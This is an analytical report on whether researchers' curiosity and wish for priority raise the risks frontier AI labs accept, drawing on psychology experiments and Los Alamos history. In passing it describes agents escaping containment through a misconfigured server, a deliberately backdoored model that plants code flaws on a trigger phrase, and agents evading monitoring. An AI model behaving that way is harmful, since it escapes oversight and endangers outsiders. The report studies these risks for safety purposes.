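# How researchers' curiosity and pursuit of credit affect the risks AI labs take

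## The question and the terms it needs

How much do researchers' curiosity and pursuit of credit add to the risks that frontier labs take? Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their experiments could harm people who have no part in them, and observers usually explain the decision to run such experiments by competition for customers, investment and national advantage. But scientists also took risks long before their work was commercial, and they have always been driven by the wish to find things out and to be recognized for finding them first.

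A team at a frontier lab might have prepared a large run of agents, which are AI models that take actions with tools over many steps, alone or together, to work on a hard problem for several days. The team could start the run this afternoon, or spend three more weeks checking the containment, meaning the barriers that keep the agents off the open internet and away from machines outside the test. The team has several reasons to start now. The result may lead to a product and revenue, and a rival lab may be preparing the same run. The team may also believe that the answer will do so much good that every week of delay leaves somebody worse off. Its members also want to know what will happen and to be first.

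The two motives at issue here are wanting to know and wanting to be first. They are distinct from the pursuit of revenue and the fear of losing it to a rival, which belong to market competition, and from belief in AI's benefits, which is a judgement about consequences and may be right. Curiosity is the wish to know something for its own sake, whatever its use. It is one form of intrinsic motivation, which covers all work that people do because the work itself rewards them. Priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. The economists Stephan and Levin (1996) include both motives in a table of what traditionally moves scientists: love of the puzzle, interest in priority, and financial reward. They add that scholars have generally doubted whether the psychological rewards of research would be enough to keep scientists at it.

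### Three parts of risk appetite

Risk appetite is how much chance of harm a person or organisation will accept for a given expected gain. Accountants and civil servants use nearly the same definition. COSO, an American body that writes risk guidance for companies, defines it as the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the British government's guidance for public bodies, makes the board responsible for deciding which principal risks to take. Both focus mainly on the organisation's own losses. COSO's example of a high appetite is a company that buys natural resources from a volatile country, where it could lose its whole investment. The Orange Book defines a principal risk as one that can seriously affect the organisation's performance or reputation, although it elsewhere reminds government of its duty to protect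 the public. AI agents that escape containment may do most of their damage to people outside the lab, so a definition for AI labs also needs to cover who is harmed.

That gives three parts: how likely the team thinks harm is, how much it wants the result, and who bears the harm. A small calculation with invented figures shows how each can decide the matter. Suppose that three weeks of checks would prevent a breach that does $1 billion of damage, and that without the checks the chance of such a breach is one in a thousand. The expected harm of skipping them is $1 million. If an early start is worth $300,000 to the team, and the team judges the chance correctly and counts all of the damage, it waits. In symbols, it starts only when

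G > p × s × H

where G is what the early start is worth to the team, p is the chance of a breach as the team judges it, H is the damage, and s is the share of the damage that the team takes into account.

Any of three changes would reverse the decision. The team may put the chance at one in ten thousand, which reduces the expected harm to $100,000. It may want the result so much that it values an early start at $2 million. Or it may count only the tenth of the damage that would fall on the lab itself, which also reduces the expected harm to $100,000. The run is equally dangerous in each case, and an outside observer would see the same decision and consider it equally reckless.

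The psychologists Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) use a similar decomposition in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*. They model a person's preference for a risky option as a × (expected benefit) + b × (perceived risk) + c. The weight b, which is negative for most people, measures how much the person dislikes perceived risk. They asked American undergraduates how likely they were to do various risky things, such as trying bungee jumping, cheating on an exam or co-signing a friend's car loan, and how risky and how rewarding each seemed. Students who were bold in one area of life were often cautious in another. These differences between areas were associated with differences in how students perceived the benefits and risks, rather than with differences in their attitude to perceived risk.

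Weber and colleagues also review work on managers, whose situation is closer to that of a lab. Entrepreneurs look daring to people who judge risks more soberly because they are too optimistic about the risks, not because they especially like taking them. Managers distinguish sharply between gambling, where they can't control the odds, and taking risks that skill can reduce. A sense of control makes a danger seem smaller, whether or not the control is real. Engineers who have built their own containment are probably subject to the same effect.

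None of these people were deciding whether to endanger strangers. Weber and colleagues cite a finding that managers show different attitudes to risk with their own money and with the company's. This is the closest evidence on whether it matters who bears the harm, but choices about money are quite different from decisions about public safety.

We should separate the parts of risk appetite because they call for different remedies, as Weber and colleagues point out about risky behaviour in general. If curiosity makes a team underrate the danger, better evidence about the danger should help. If curiosity makes the team want the answer more, the same evidence may change nothing, because the team already knows the odds and accepts them. If the harm would fall on outsiders, even a perfectly informed team can choose badly for them, and only a rule or a cost that makes the team take their losses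 into account will correct this. So we need to ask which part of the appetite curiosity changes, and which part the pursuit of credit changes.

### How science pays in credit

In 1957 the sociologist Robert K. Merton observed that scientists give a finding away when they publish it, because anyone may then use it without paying them. The only property right they keep is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result. Hill and Stein (2025) quote this passage at the start of *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. On this view, when scientists argue over who made a discovery first, the dispute is about property and not just vanity.

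*Toward a new economics of science*, by the economists Dasgupta and David (1994), asked what such a system of reward accomplishes. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, by Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), draws on that work to explain the reasoning. Those who fund research cannot see how hard a scientist works. If they paid for effort, an idle scientist could claim to have worked hard and nobody could refute it. They can inspect a published discovery, so they can pay for that instead. Paying the runner-up is difficult, because once a result is out anyone can copy it and claim to have nearly got there. That leaves a prize for coming first. A scientist can claim it only by publishing her discovery, so the prize makes her publish as well as work hard. It takes the form of promotion, grants, medals and the esteem of colleagues. If the prize were their only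 income, scientists who lost a race would have nothing to live on, so universities add a fixed salary, largely for teaching.

The benefits are large. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, lists quick checking of new findings, less duplicated work, and the chance for a discovery to reach people with skills or equipment the discoverer lacks. All three matter for safety. For example, a researcher who finds a way for agents to evade monitoring software and publishes it for the credit warns every other lab, but without an interest in credit they might only have mentioned it to a colleague.

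The same rule also causes problems. David describes a conflict between the cooperation that scientists profess and the rivalry that a race for priority rewards. Barba Navaretti and colleagues note that scientists keep partial results to themselves for fear that rivals will use them to reach the more important ones. Competing teams also tend to choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society.

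For the team with the agents, the more important loss from a delay is credit. The public benefits from a discovery whoever makes it, but individual scientists care very much about making it themselves. Barba Navaretti and colleagues quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who said that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling and almost certainly soon. If a team delays by three weeks, the world therefore gets the answer three weeks late, or with no delay if another lab finds it in the meantime. The team, however, may lose most of the credit. How much it would lose depends on the priority premium, the extra credit the first finder gets over the second. Hill and Stein estimated that this premium was well short of all the credit in the one field they measured. In the calculation above, the premium makes G larger, and it can be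 large for the team even when the public gains almost nothing from the early start.

The priority rule also does little to reward containment. It rewards success that other people can see, not effort or good intentions, and three weeks spent on barriers that then hold is especially hard to see. Scrutiny from other scientists doesn't make up for this, because it begins when a result comes out. That is early enough to catch a mistaken finding but too late to stop an accident during the experiment.

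### Four kinds of risky AI experiment

In this report, a risky AI experiment is a training run, test or agent run that could harm people outside the lab if it went wrong. Most of what labs do every day doesn't meet this definition, but four kinds of work can.

- Training a much more capable model. A lab trains a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. Its engineers may have a fair idea of how much better the model will be on average and a poor idea of which particular skills it will have, so they may learn only afterwards that it can break into a bank's software.
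- Running many agents with real tools. A lab gives a thousand agents a shared task, command-line access and a week. One of them finds a badly configured server that leads out of the test, and the others learn of it.
- Giving a model bad traits on purpose in order to study them. Researchers train a model to write sound code except when a certain phrase appears, and then to plant a flaw. They want to know whether ordinary safety training removes the habit. The danger is that someone steals the model, or that its code ends up in real software.
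- Letting AI do AI research. A model proposes changes to the way the lab trains its successor, runs the tests and picks the winner, while the staff read a summary. A fault can pass into the next model before anyone has noticed it in this one.

The kinds overlap. The agent run the team wants to start this afternoon would also be AI research done by AI if the hard problem were how to train a better model.

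A lab can sell a more capable model, so revenue alone could explain its hurry to train one. Nobody sells a model with a hidden tendency to sabotage, so if researchers hurry an experiment with such a model, the likelier reasons are curiosity, the wish to publish first, and the belief that the findings will make later models safer.

### Telling the motives apart

Inside a company, credit and profit usually come together. A lab that solves a famous problem wins the admiration of scientists and also attracts talented applicants and investors. A manager who approved the work may have wanted any of these. The researchers who proposed it may not know how much they were motivated by curiosity, ambition or loyalty to the firm, and if asked, they may say curiosity because it is the most flattering answer.

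The motives can be told apart when they call for different actions. Barba Navaretti and colleagues describe the case of the transistor, which a group at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, discovered in late December 1947. The company wanted time to understand the device and file patents, while the inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, had an interest in publishing quickly to secure credit for being first. The company had a good commercial reason for secrecy, since by one estimate about twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor just from knowing that it was possible. Its commercial interest prevailed over the scientific one for about seven months. It filed its first patent application in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret until just before the inventors' paper was published.

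An AI lab faces the same choice when it decides whether to publish a method or keep it secret. Publishing a method that rivals can use is hard to explain by market incentives alone, though not impossible, since good researchers like to work where they can publish. A lab can also announce a result but withhold the method. This earns much of the fame and helps rivals less, but it still helps them because, as David points out, knowing that something can be done is an important step towards finding out how.

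Such conflicts are too rare, and too seldom public, to support the whole argument, so we also need to look at settings where one of the motives is missing. Much of academic science has no market for its product. Hill and Stein contrast patent races, in which inventors compete for profits, with priority races, in which researchers compete for journal placement, citations and the recognition of their peers. If academics cut corners because they fear being scooped, meaning that another team working on the same problem publishes first, customers are not the cause. Money still plays some part, because salaries and grants follow recognition.

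If a project's only rival drops out and the staff carry on at the same pace, fear of the rival no longer explains their work. Curiosity might explain it, but so might habit, orders, or a belief that the result will be useful. The historian has to weigh these explanations using what people wrote and did.

Credit is the easiest of the motives to remove, because a psychologist can do it in a laboratory. If volunteers can accept a small harm to learn an answer, but the answer earns them no money and nobody will ever hear that they found it, they have little reason to accept except curiosity. This test is limited because the harm is mild and falls on the volunteers themselves, whereas an AI lab's agents could harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

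## How curiosity leads people to accept risk

Psychologists have offered to give volunteers a useless answer if they accepted something unpleasant, often an electric shock, and counted how many agreed. These experiments are the best evidence that curiosity alone can make people accept harm, and one of them helps to identify which part of risk appetite curiosity changes.

### Curiosity as an appetite

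Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a form of deprivation that begins when a person notices a gap in what she knows. For example, she doesn't miss the explanation of a card trick until she has seen the trick, and then not knowing it bothers her. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but passes quickly, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why the answer so often disappoints.

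Later researchers have compared this state with hunger. They treat knowledge, like food, as a reward, and think the prospect of it can set off "incentive salience", a strong feeling of wanting that can lead people to act against their better judgement. *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hungry diner who finds everything on the menu more appealing than usual.

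Researchers disagree about whether curiosity is pleasant. Noordewier (2020) describes it as a mix of two motives, the wish to stop not knowing and the wish to discover something new. In the lottery experiments of *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, people were more curious but less happy when the outcome was harder to predict, which suggests they wanted the answer partly to end an unpleasant state. Lau and colleagues think wanting the answer can explain the behaviour without any such discomfort. The disagreement matters little for a lab, because on either view a specific open question should make people more curious than a general lack of knowledge. A team that has prepared a run of agents and only needs to start it has a very specific open question.

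### Pens, noises and insects

In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Hsee and Ruan ran four experiments to test whether people would expose themselves to something unpleasant just to resolve uncertainty. In the first, 54 students waited for what they thought was the real study. Ten pens, supposedly left over from an earlier experiment, lay on the table, and the students could click them to pass the time. Half of the students (27, according to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*) knew what each pen would do, because the five that gave a shock had red stickers and the five that did nothing had green ones. The other half saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some had batteries. The shock was about 60 volts, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016).

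The averages appear in the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*. Students who knew what the pens did clicked about three, one green and two red, while students who didn't know clicked about five. The difference in shocks was smaller if half of the yellow pens were live, because five clicks would then give two or three shocks, compared with two for the informed students. The informed students also clicked more painful pens than harmless ones, so some were probably bored or curious about the shock itself.

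The second experiment is better evidence, because the students could choose among ten pens of each colour. They clicked more of the uncertain pens than of either the harmless pens or the ones certain to give a shock. Boredom is a reason to click any pen, so it explains this preference less well.

Hsee and Ruan then replaced the shocks with sounds. Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* describes how 53 students each sat at a screen with 48 buttons. A button marked "nails" played fingernails on a chalkboard, one marked "water" played running water, and one marked with a question mark was equally likely to play either. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, and those who saw mostly labelled buttons clicked about 28. The students who clicked more felt worse afterwards, much as Loewenstein's account would predict.

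In the last experiment, people online could uncover hidden pictures of centipedes, cockroaches and other insects. Again they uncovered more when they didn't know what was underneath. But when the researchers first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice, they uncovered fewer and felt happier. Apparently many of them hadn't already considered how they would feel, since the question should have changed nothing for people who had done so and decided that finding out was worth it.

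Hsee has extended the argument to scientists, asking in Chicago Booth Review whether people study how to manipulate the human genome or build new weapons of mass destruction partly out of curiosity, "without sufficient attention to potential risks". This was speculation. The participants in his experiments were students and online volunteers, and they risked at most a brief shock.

### Attempts to repeat the result

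The closest follow-up gave mixed results at first. In *Uncertainty drives exploration of negative information across younger and older adults*, Yagi, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2023) adapted the insect task in four studies with 407 people. Participants saw a covered picture with a label and chose whether to uncover it. The label either named the animal or described it only as something like a mosquito but not a mosquito. In the first study, uncertainty raised the share of unpleasant pictures that 35 Japanese students chose to see from 32% to 47%. The second study repeated the procedure and found practically no difference among 48 other students (28% against 29%), but among 48 older adults the share rose from 34% to 47%.

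In two further studies, people chose between two covered pictures, so they could always avoid the more unpleasant one. Uncertainty made them choose unpleasant pictures about six percentage points more often, both in Japan and in an online sample of 180 people tested in English. The effect is probably real but modest, and most people avoided the unpleasant pictures most of the time.

*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) poses a more serious difficulty for the idea that uncertainty itself attracts people. The researchers left people alone with their thoughts, usually for 15 minutes, and let them give themselves shocks that they had earlier rated as slightly painful or worse. Of the 70 people in the first experiment, 62 shocked themselves. Many people in these experiments were apparently curious about how the shocks would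 feel. They could choose a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one, or one of random strength. If uncertainty were the attraction, the random shock should have been the favourite, but it wasn't. Perhaps it left too little to find out, since everyone knew they would get a shock of some strength.

In their second experiment, Eder and colleagues had 59 people try every shock beforehand. Of these, 80% later shocked themselves, compared with 89% in the first experiment, and the researchers thought the trial had satisfied some of the participants' curiosity. The evidence for this is weak, because chance variation in the two groups would produce a fall that large about one time in eight even if the trial made no difference. The typical person in the second experiment also took more shocks, 22 compared with 10.

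The evidence is stronger that people will give up a little for useless knowledge. In *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021) used a game in which players inflate a balloon to earn points and lose them if it bursts. Players who had stopped in time could then give up a little to see how much more they might have won. They did so even though the balloon's limit changed at random each round, which made the information of little use for the next one, and seeing it mostly made them regret their caution. The researchers found this in five experiments with 150 people and in a preregistered experiment, whose plan they had recorded in advance, with 361 people. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) found the same with 38 people, who waited up to six seconds for the information.

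### A magic trick and a wheel of fortune

None of this explains why people take the risk. A student who clicks a yellow pen may badly want to know what it does, or may have convinced himself that it is probably harmless. Lau and colleagues separated these two parts of risk appetite by showing people the odds.

Experimenters at the University of Reading first found, for each volunteer, an electric shock that was uncomfortable but not painful. The volunteers then watched short videos of magic tricks and rated from 1 to 7 how curious they were to learn each secret. After each video, a wheel of fortune showed their chance of winning a gamble, from one in six to five in six, and they could accept or refuse it. A win earned a token that might let them see the secret after the session, and a loss earned a token that might lengthen the shock they expected at the end. Other trials offered the same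 gamble for food, and the volunteers had arrived after at least two hours without eating. The secret of a magic trick has no practical use, and learning it earned the volunteers no money or recognition.

In the first experiment, 32 volunteers refused more often when the wheel showed a higher chance of a shock, so they did want to avoid it. But at any given chance of a shock, they accepted more often when they were more curious. Each one-unit increase in curiosity on the statistical model's scale multiplied the odds of accepting by about 3.2 (margin of error about 2.3 to 4.4). Someone who would otherwise accept half of such gambles would then accept about three quarters. The figure for wanting the food was almost the same, 3.1. The researchers measured curiosity and did not assign it, so the tricks that made people most curious may also have differed in other ways. However, the same people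 judged 45 different tricks, so the result doesn't simply reflect a difference between bold and timid people.

The second experiment, with 29 people, tested whether curiosity distorted their sense of the odds. Before deciding, each volunteer looked at the wheel and estimated the chance of winning or losing. The estimates followed the wheel closely, and curiosity had no detectable effect on them. A statistical comparison favoured the explanation without curiosity by about 175 to one. The volunteers knew the risk, but they again gambled more often when they rated what they could win more highly, because they wanted the answer.

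In the previous section's calculation, a team starts when G > p × s × H, and curiosity raises G (the value of starting) without changing p (the judged chance of harm). Better estimates of the danger may therefore do little to deter researchers who badly want an answer.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, the volunteers saw the odds on a wheel, which left little room for wishful thinking. An AI team has to use incomplete tests to estimate the chance that its agents will escape, and curiosity may well bias that estimate. Second, Lau and colleagues didn't ask how bad the shock seemed. Curious volunteers may have minded it less when they chose, which would lower H, the damage, as well as raise G. The insect experiment suggests something similar, since people took less of the unpleasant option once they had to imagine how they would feel.

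Lau and colleagues then scanned the brains of 61 people, using magic tricks for about half and trivia questions for the rest. The striatum, a region that also responds to food and money, was more active when people accepted a gamble than when they refused, whether the prize was an answer or a snack. This supports the comparison with hunger, although the researchers caution that the striatum has other functions. They also found that part of the striatum was less strongly connected to an area involved in anticipating pain when people accepted a gamble. They call their interpretation of this speculative, but it would fit the idea that wanting an answer makes the expected harm less vivid.

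The volunteers never received a shock. In the later experiments, 89% of them rated their expectation of one at 3 or more out of 5, so most probably took the threat seriously.

### Whether curious people take more risks

These results concern curiosity as a passing state. There is only poor evidence that curiosity as a lasting trait also makes people reckless. If it did, labs that hire the most curious applicants would be selecting for risk-taking.

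Yagi and colleagues gave participants questionnaires on curiosity and sensation seeking, but none of the scores predicted who would look at unpleasant pictures under uncertainty. Older adults rated themselves as less curious than younger adults on several scales but were at least as willing to look. *The Impact of Epistemic Curiosity on Traffic Risky Behavior* links curiosity to many kinds of risky behaviour, but some of the evidence it cites comes from Hsee and Ruan, who tested the effect of an uncertain situation rather than of a curious personality.

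Some studies find a connection between curiosity and risk-taking, but part of it may come from the way psychologists define curiosity. In the Chinese sample of *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity*, impulsive sensation seeking correlated with every kind of curiosity measured. But *The Impact of Specific Psychological Characteristics on Decision-Making Under the Different Conditions* points out that one widely used questionnaire counts thrill seeking as a dimension of curiosity, and that very curious people do not necessarily seek physical danger. A mathematician who spends ten years on one problem, for example, is very curious but may be unwilling to drive fast.

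So a lab would probably gain little by screening out curious applicants, and would lose good researchers. Whether people accept a risk seems to depend less on how curious they are in general than on the situation, especially whether they have a particular question in mind and can answer it at once.

### When other people would be hurt

Participants in these studies could not satisfy their curiosity by putting a stranger at risk, so the studies provide no direct evidence on the case that matters most for AI labs.

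The closest evidence comes from a 2014 experiment about money, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Crockett and colleagues found that people were more willing to hurt themselves for profit than to hurt somebody else. If the same is true of curiosity, people who would take a risk for themselves would hesitate to impose it on others, and the shock experiments overstate the problem. But the magazine also notes that people respond quite differently to another person's physical pain than to a financial loss. Agents that escape from a test may do damage that is mostly financial and falls on people the researchers will never meet, in which case this restraint could be much weaker.

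A psychologist could test this by changing the wheel of fortune so that a losing gamble might give the shock to a stranger. If curiosity still made people more likely to accept the gamble, the case for worrying about labs would be much stronger.

The shock experiments are also a poor guide to ordinary delays. A volunteer who refused a gamble gave up his chance of learning the secret, whereas a team that spends three weeks on checks still gets its answer three weeks later. Curiosity gives the team a reason to start now only to the extent that waiting is hard. If a check might rule out the experiment altogether, the team is closer to the volunteer's position, and we should expect curiosity to affect its judgement more.

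How hard it is to wait probably depends on how long curiosity lasts. If it passes as quickly as Loewenstein thought, even a short compulsory pause might remove much of the impatience. But people in the magic-trick experiments were reacting to a video that lasts about 20 seconds. Researchers may spend years on one question, as the physicists who built the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos did, and their curiosity may not fade during a short pause. It may also be stronger than curiosity about a magic trick, so the experiments could underestimate its effect as easily as overestimate it.

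### Curiosity about what could go wrong

Curiosity can also make a lab safer. An engineer who is fascinated by the question of whether AI agents could escape through a badly configured server will probably look harder for a way out than one who has only been told to fill in a checklist, and may well be the one who asks for time to investigate.

The experiments give this view some support. In the first study by Yagi and colleagues, uncertainty made people look more often at unpleasant animals but hardly affected how often they looked at neutral ones. The later studies, which also included pleasant animals, found the same pattern. In *Choosing the negative*, a 2017 experiment by the psychologist Suzanne Oosterwijk, people chose which of two pictures to look at for longer. They picked negative social images, such as scenes of conflict, more often than neutral ones, and their choices correlated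 with how interested they felt. People who particularly want to know about bad things are useful in a lab that needs to find its own faults.

But other motives work against curiosity. Yagi and colleagues' first group of students looked at 88% of the neutral pictures and only 40% of the unpleasant ones, so uncertainty only partly offset a strong preference for not looking at unpleasant pictures. *The demand for and avoidance of information* offers a possible reason by suggesting that people seek information about questions they like to think about and avoid information about questions they don't. A team that hopes to start its run this afternoon may enjoy thinking about what the agents will discover much more than about whether the containment leaks, so its curiosity may not lead it to investigate the more dangerous gap in its knowledge.

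Even an engineer who is mainly curious about hazards may favour a risky experiment. She can answer some questions about containment safely, for example by reading the server configuration or testing the barriers with a weak model. But the quickest way to learn whether capable agents can escape is to let them try, so her curiosity gives her one more reason to run the experiment.

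## Los Alamos after the race with Germany ended

Los Alamos was the secret laboratory in New Mexico where American and British scientists built the first atomic bombs. Many of them joined because they feared Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence knew Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the scientists kept working. Their decision to continue is a rough natural experiment in what else motivates such work. Scientific credit was less of a motive than usual, since the physicists knew they couldn't publish.

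### When the race ended

Alsos, an Allied mission, followed the advancing armies to search for German nuclear research. In late November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was still at an early stage. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had apparently heard earlier. In *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 1989), he recalled that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The date surprised his interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, but Rotblat was sure of it because the news made him decide to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the laboratory tested its first bomb on 16 July, in the Trinity test.

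Most of the staff learned later than Rotblat how little Germany had achieved toward a bomb. Robert Wilson, who led the research division, said in the museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* (1982) that he and his colleagues understood this only at the end of the war. The race therefore ended nine months before the test for Rotblat, but only about ten weeks before it for a colleague who waited for certainty. By then the bomb was nearly finished, leaving much less work to abandon.

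### Why the others stayed

Rotblat explained his decision in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", part of which the museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*. He also asked why other scientists had not left. The reason he heard most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", the urge to find out whether the calculations were right. These colleagues thought they should wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others wanted to wait until Japan was beaten, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

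This is direct testimony that curiosity mattered, but it has limits. Rotblat was describing scientists with a social conscience, whom he considered a minority. He thought the majority were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He did not count the answers. He heard some before he announced his decision and others long after the war, because security officers had forbidden him to discuss it in between. In the later conversations, his colleagues already knew what the bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they may have found curiosity easier to admit to than ambition.

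Rotblat gave a slightly different account in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. He said that his colleagues, having gone so far, wanted to see whether the theory worked in practice, and then perhaps they would leave. In this account, curiosity is hard to separate from a reluctance to abandon unfinished work, because a physicist who left would also lose access to the answer, like a volunteer who refused the gamble in the magic-trick experiments.

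Wilson remembered a more political discussion. Early in 1945 he called a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would cause trouble with the security officers, but then came and dominated it. About twenty people discussed why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was practically won. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would meet in San Francisco that April to set up the United Nations, and argued that they should not plan the peace without knowing that such a weapon existed. The group suspected that the military would otherwise keep the weapon secret, so they agreed to build and demonstrate it.

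In his 1982 interview, Wilson called this a "rationalization", and the dates support him. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, nearly three weeks before Trinity, and the laboratory did not slow down after missing that deadline. One could still argue that the world should know about the bomb when it makes peace. But if people carry on after their stated reason no longer applies, it probably wasn't their main reason.

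Wilson found his own conduct hard to explain. He had been a pacifist before the war, and in the documentary *Day After Trinity* he describes the "patriotic fever" that then took hold. He says he would like to think he would have left when Germany was defeated, but that people were not thinking about it and he knew of nobody who had left. Rotblat had left, and *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him, calls him the only scientist who did so on moral grounds once the Germans were clearly going to fail. Before he left, intelligence officers confronted Chadwick with a file that accused Rotblat of spying for the Soviet Union. They admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat keep his reason for leaving secret. He told his colleagues he was worried about his wife in Poland, so anyone else with doubts had no example to follow.

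### Doing first and arguing afterwards

At the April 1954 hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance, Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" about the hydrogen bomb. It is the best-known statement of how scientific temptation can lead people to act before deliberating, though people often quote it as if he had said it about the atomic bomb in 1945. In October 1949, when the available designs were unpromising, a committee he chaired had advised against a rush to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer's opposition ended.

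Oppenheimer told the hearing that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. Rotblat's curious colleagues had done the same when they postponed the debate until after the test. The delay matters because a successful test shows other countries that the weapon works. By then it is too late to ask whether anybody should have it, and the remaining questions are about who controls it and how they use it.

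The remark is weak evidence about 1945. Oppenheimer made it nine years later, when he was defending himself and needed to explain why he had changed his mind. The 1951 design also changed the military situation, since the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and might find the same design. He could have dropped his opposition for that reason, regardless of how elegant the physics was. Wilson's group at Los Alamos also argued before the bomb succeeded, with Oppenheimer in the room, so it is not quite true that the argument came only after success. Their argument made no difference to the work.

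Oppenheimer gave a fuller account much closer to the events, in a speech to the laboratory's scientists on 2 November 1945, which Los Alamos published in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He listed as motives the fear that the enemy would get the bomb first, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the hope that the United States would handle the weapon better than other countries. He warned that people's explanations of their motives may not be adequate, but said the real reason was "an organic necessity", because a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". He said scientists believe that it is good to find out how the world works, and good to give mankind as much power over it as possible. The first belief is close to curiosity, but the second is a judgement about benefits.

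Oppenheimer was wrong that scientists cannot stop. Rotblat stopped working on the bomb, and from 1940 physicists in the United States withheld papers on fission so that Germany would not see them. Oppenheimer also said in the same speech that nobody had learned very much, in a deep sense, from building the bomb. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, makes a similar distinction in *The Day After Trinity* between wanting to discover nature's deep secrets and wanting to build a mechanism that works. By 1945 the physicists had one narrow question left, whether the bomb would explode as they had calculated. On Loewenstein's account, such a specific gap in their knowledge should be hard to leave open.

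### Japan, orders, momentum and the Soviet Union

The war with Japan gave people a reason to continue that had nothing to do with curiosity. American commanders were planning to invade Japan in November 1945 and expected heavy losses. Rotblat said in an interview with the National Security Archive that many colleagues had wanted the bomb only as a deterrent, but that as they learned how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners, they came to think the Allies might have to use it. Anyone who believed the bomb would end the war sooner could feel a duty to stay.

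Orders explain why the laboratory stayed open. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project for the army, had spent close to $2 billion and would not have closed the laboratory just because Germany was losing. Orders are a weaker explanation for why the scientists stayed, since many were civilians and could have asked to leave. But leaving could be unpleasant, as the accusations against Rotblat show.

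Rivalry with the Soviet Union is harder to assess. In his 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In the interview with Sherwin four years later, he remembered Groves calling this one purpose of the project, a much weaker claim. The timing of the test is better evidence. Groves pressed the laboratory to have a result by 17 July, when President Truman's conference with Stalin opened at Potsdam, so the people who set the schedule were thinking about the Soviet Union. But Groves's remark shocked Rotblat, who hardly mentioned it to anyone at Los Alamos, so it probably doesn't explain why his colleagues stayed.

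The momentum of a large group of people who worked long hours together and enjoyed it also helped keep the project going. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who got to know many of the younger staff after the war, says in *The Day After Trinity* that for them it was "the most marvelous time of their lives". This enjoyment is intrinsic motivation, but only part of it is curiosity, since a young man can love the company, the mountains and the sense of being needed without caring much about the scientific answer.

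Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory worked for the same general during the same war, but they had finished most of their technical work by early 1945. That June, a group of them sent the government a report that argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning and proposed a demonstration instead. Scientists at Los Alamos, where the main question was still open, made no comparable protest before the test. This contrast gives a little support to the idea that an unanswered question crowds out deliberation, but the Chicago scientists also had more free time, and some of the most politically active physicists happened to work there.

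Curiosity can explain at most why the staff kept working until the Trinity test. The test showed that the bomb worked, and they went on preparing bombs for use. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was a different type, which the laboratory hadn't tested because its physicists were confident it would work. If curiosity had been the main motive, we would expect many people to have left in late July. Japan announced its surrender in mid-August, so we can't tell whether those who left that autumn did so because their curiosity was satisfied or because the war was over.

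People like Rotblat, who said he would never have joined without the fear of a German bomb, needed that fear to start the work, but the project continued without it. In the earlier calculation, G, the value of going ahead, lost one of its largest components, and the others were enough to keep the project going. An AI lab that starts a dangerous project because of a rival might likewise continue if the rival stopped. We can't tell from Los Alamos how much of the lab's remaining motive would be curiosity.

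### Whether the bomb could set fire to the air

The same scientists also carefully examined the worst danger anyone had thought of. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting Oppenheimer led in Berkeley, Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen, but Oppenheimer still took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later statement that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

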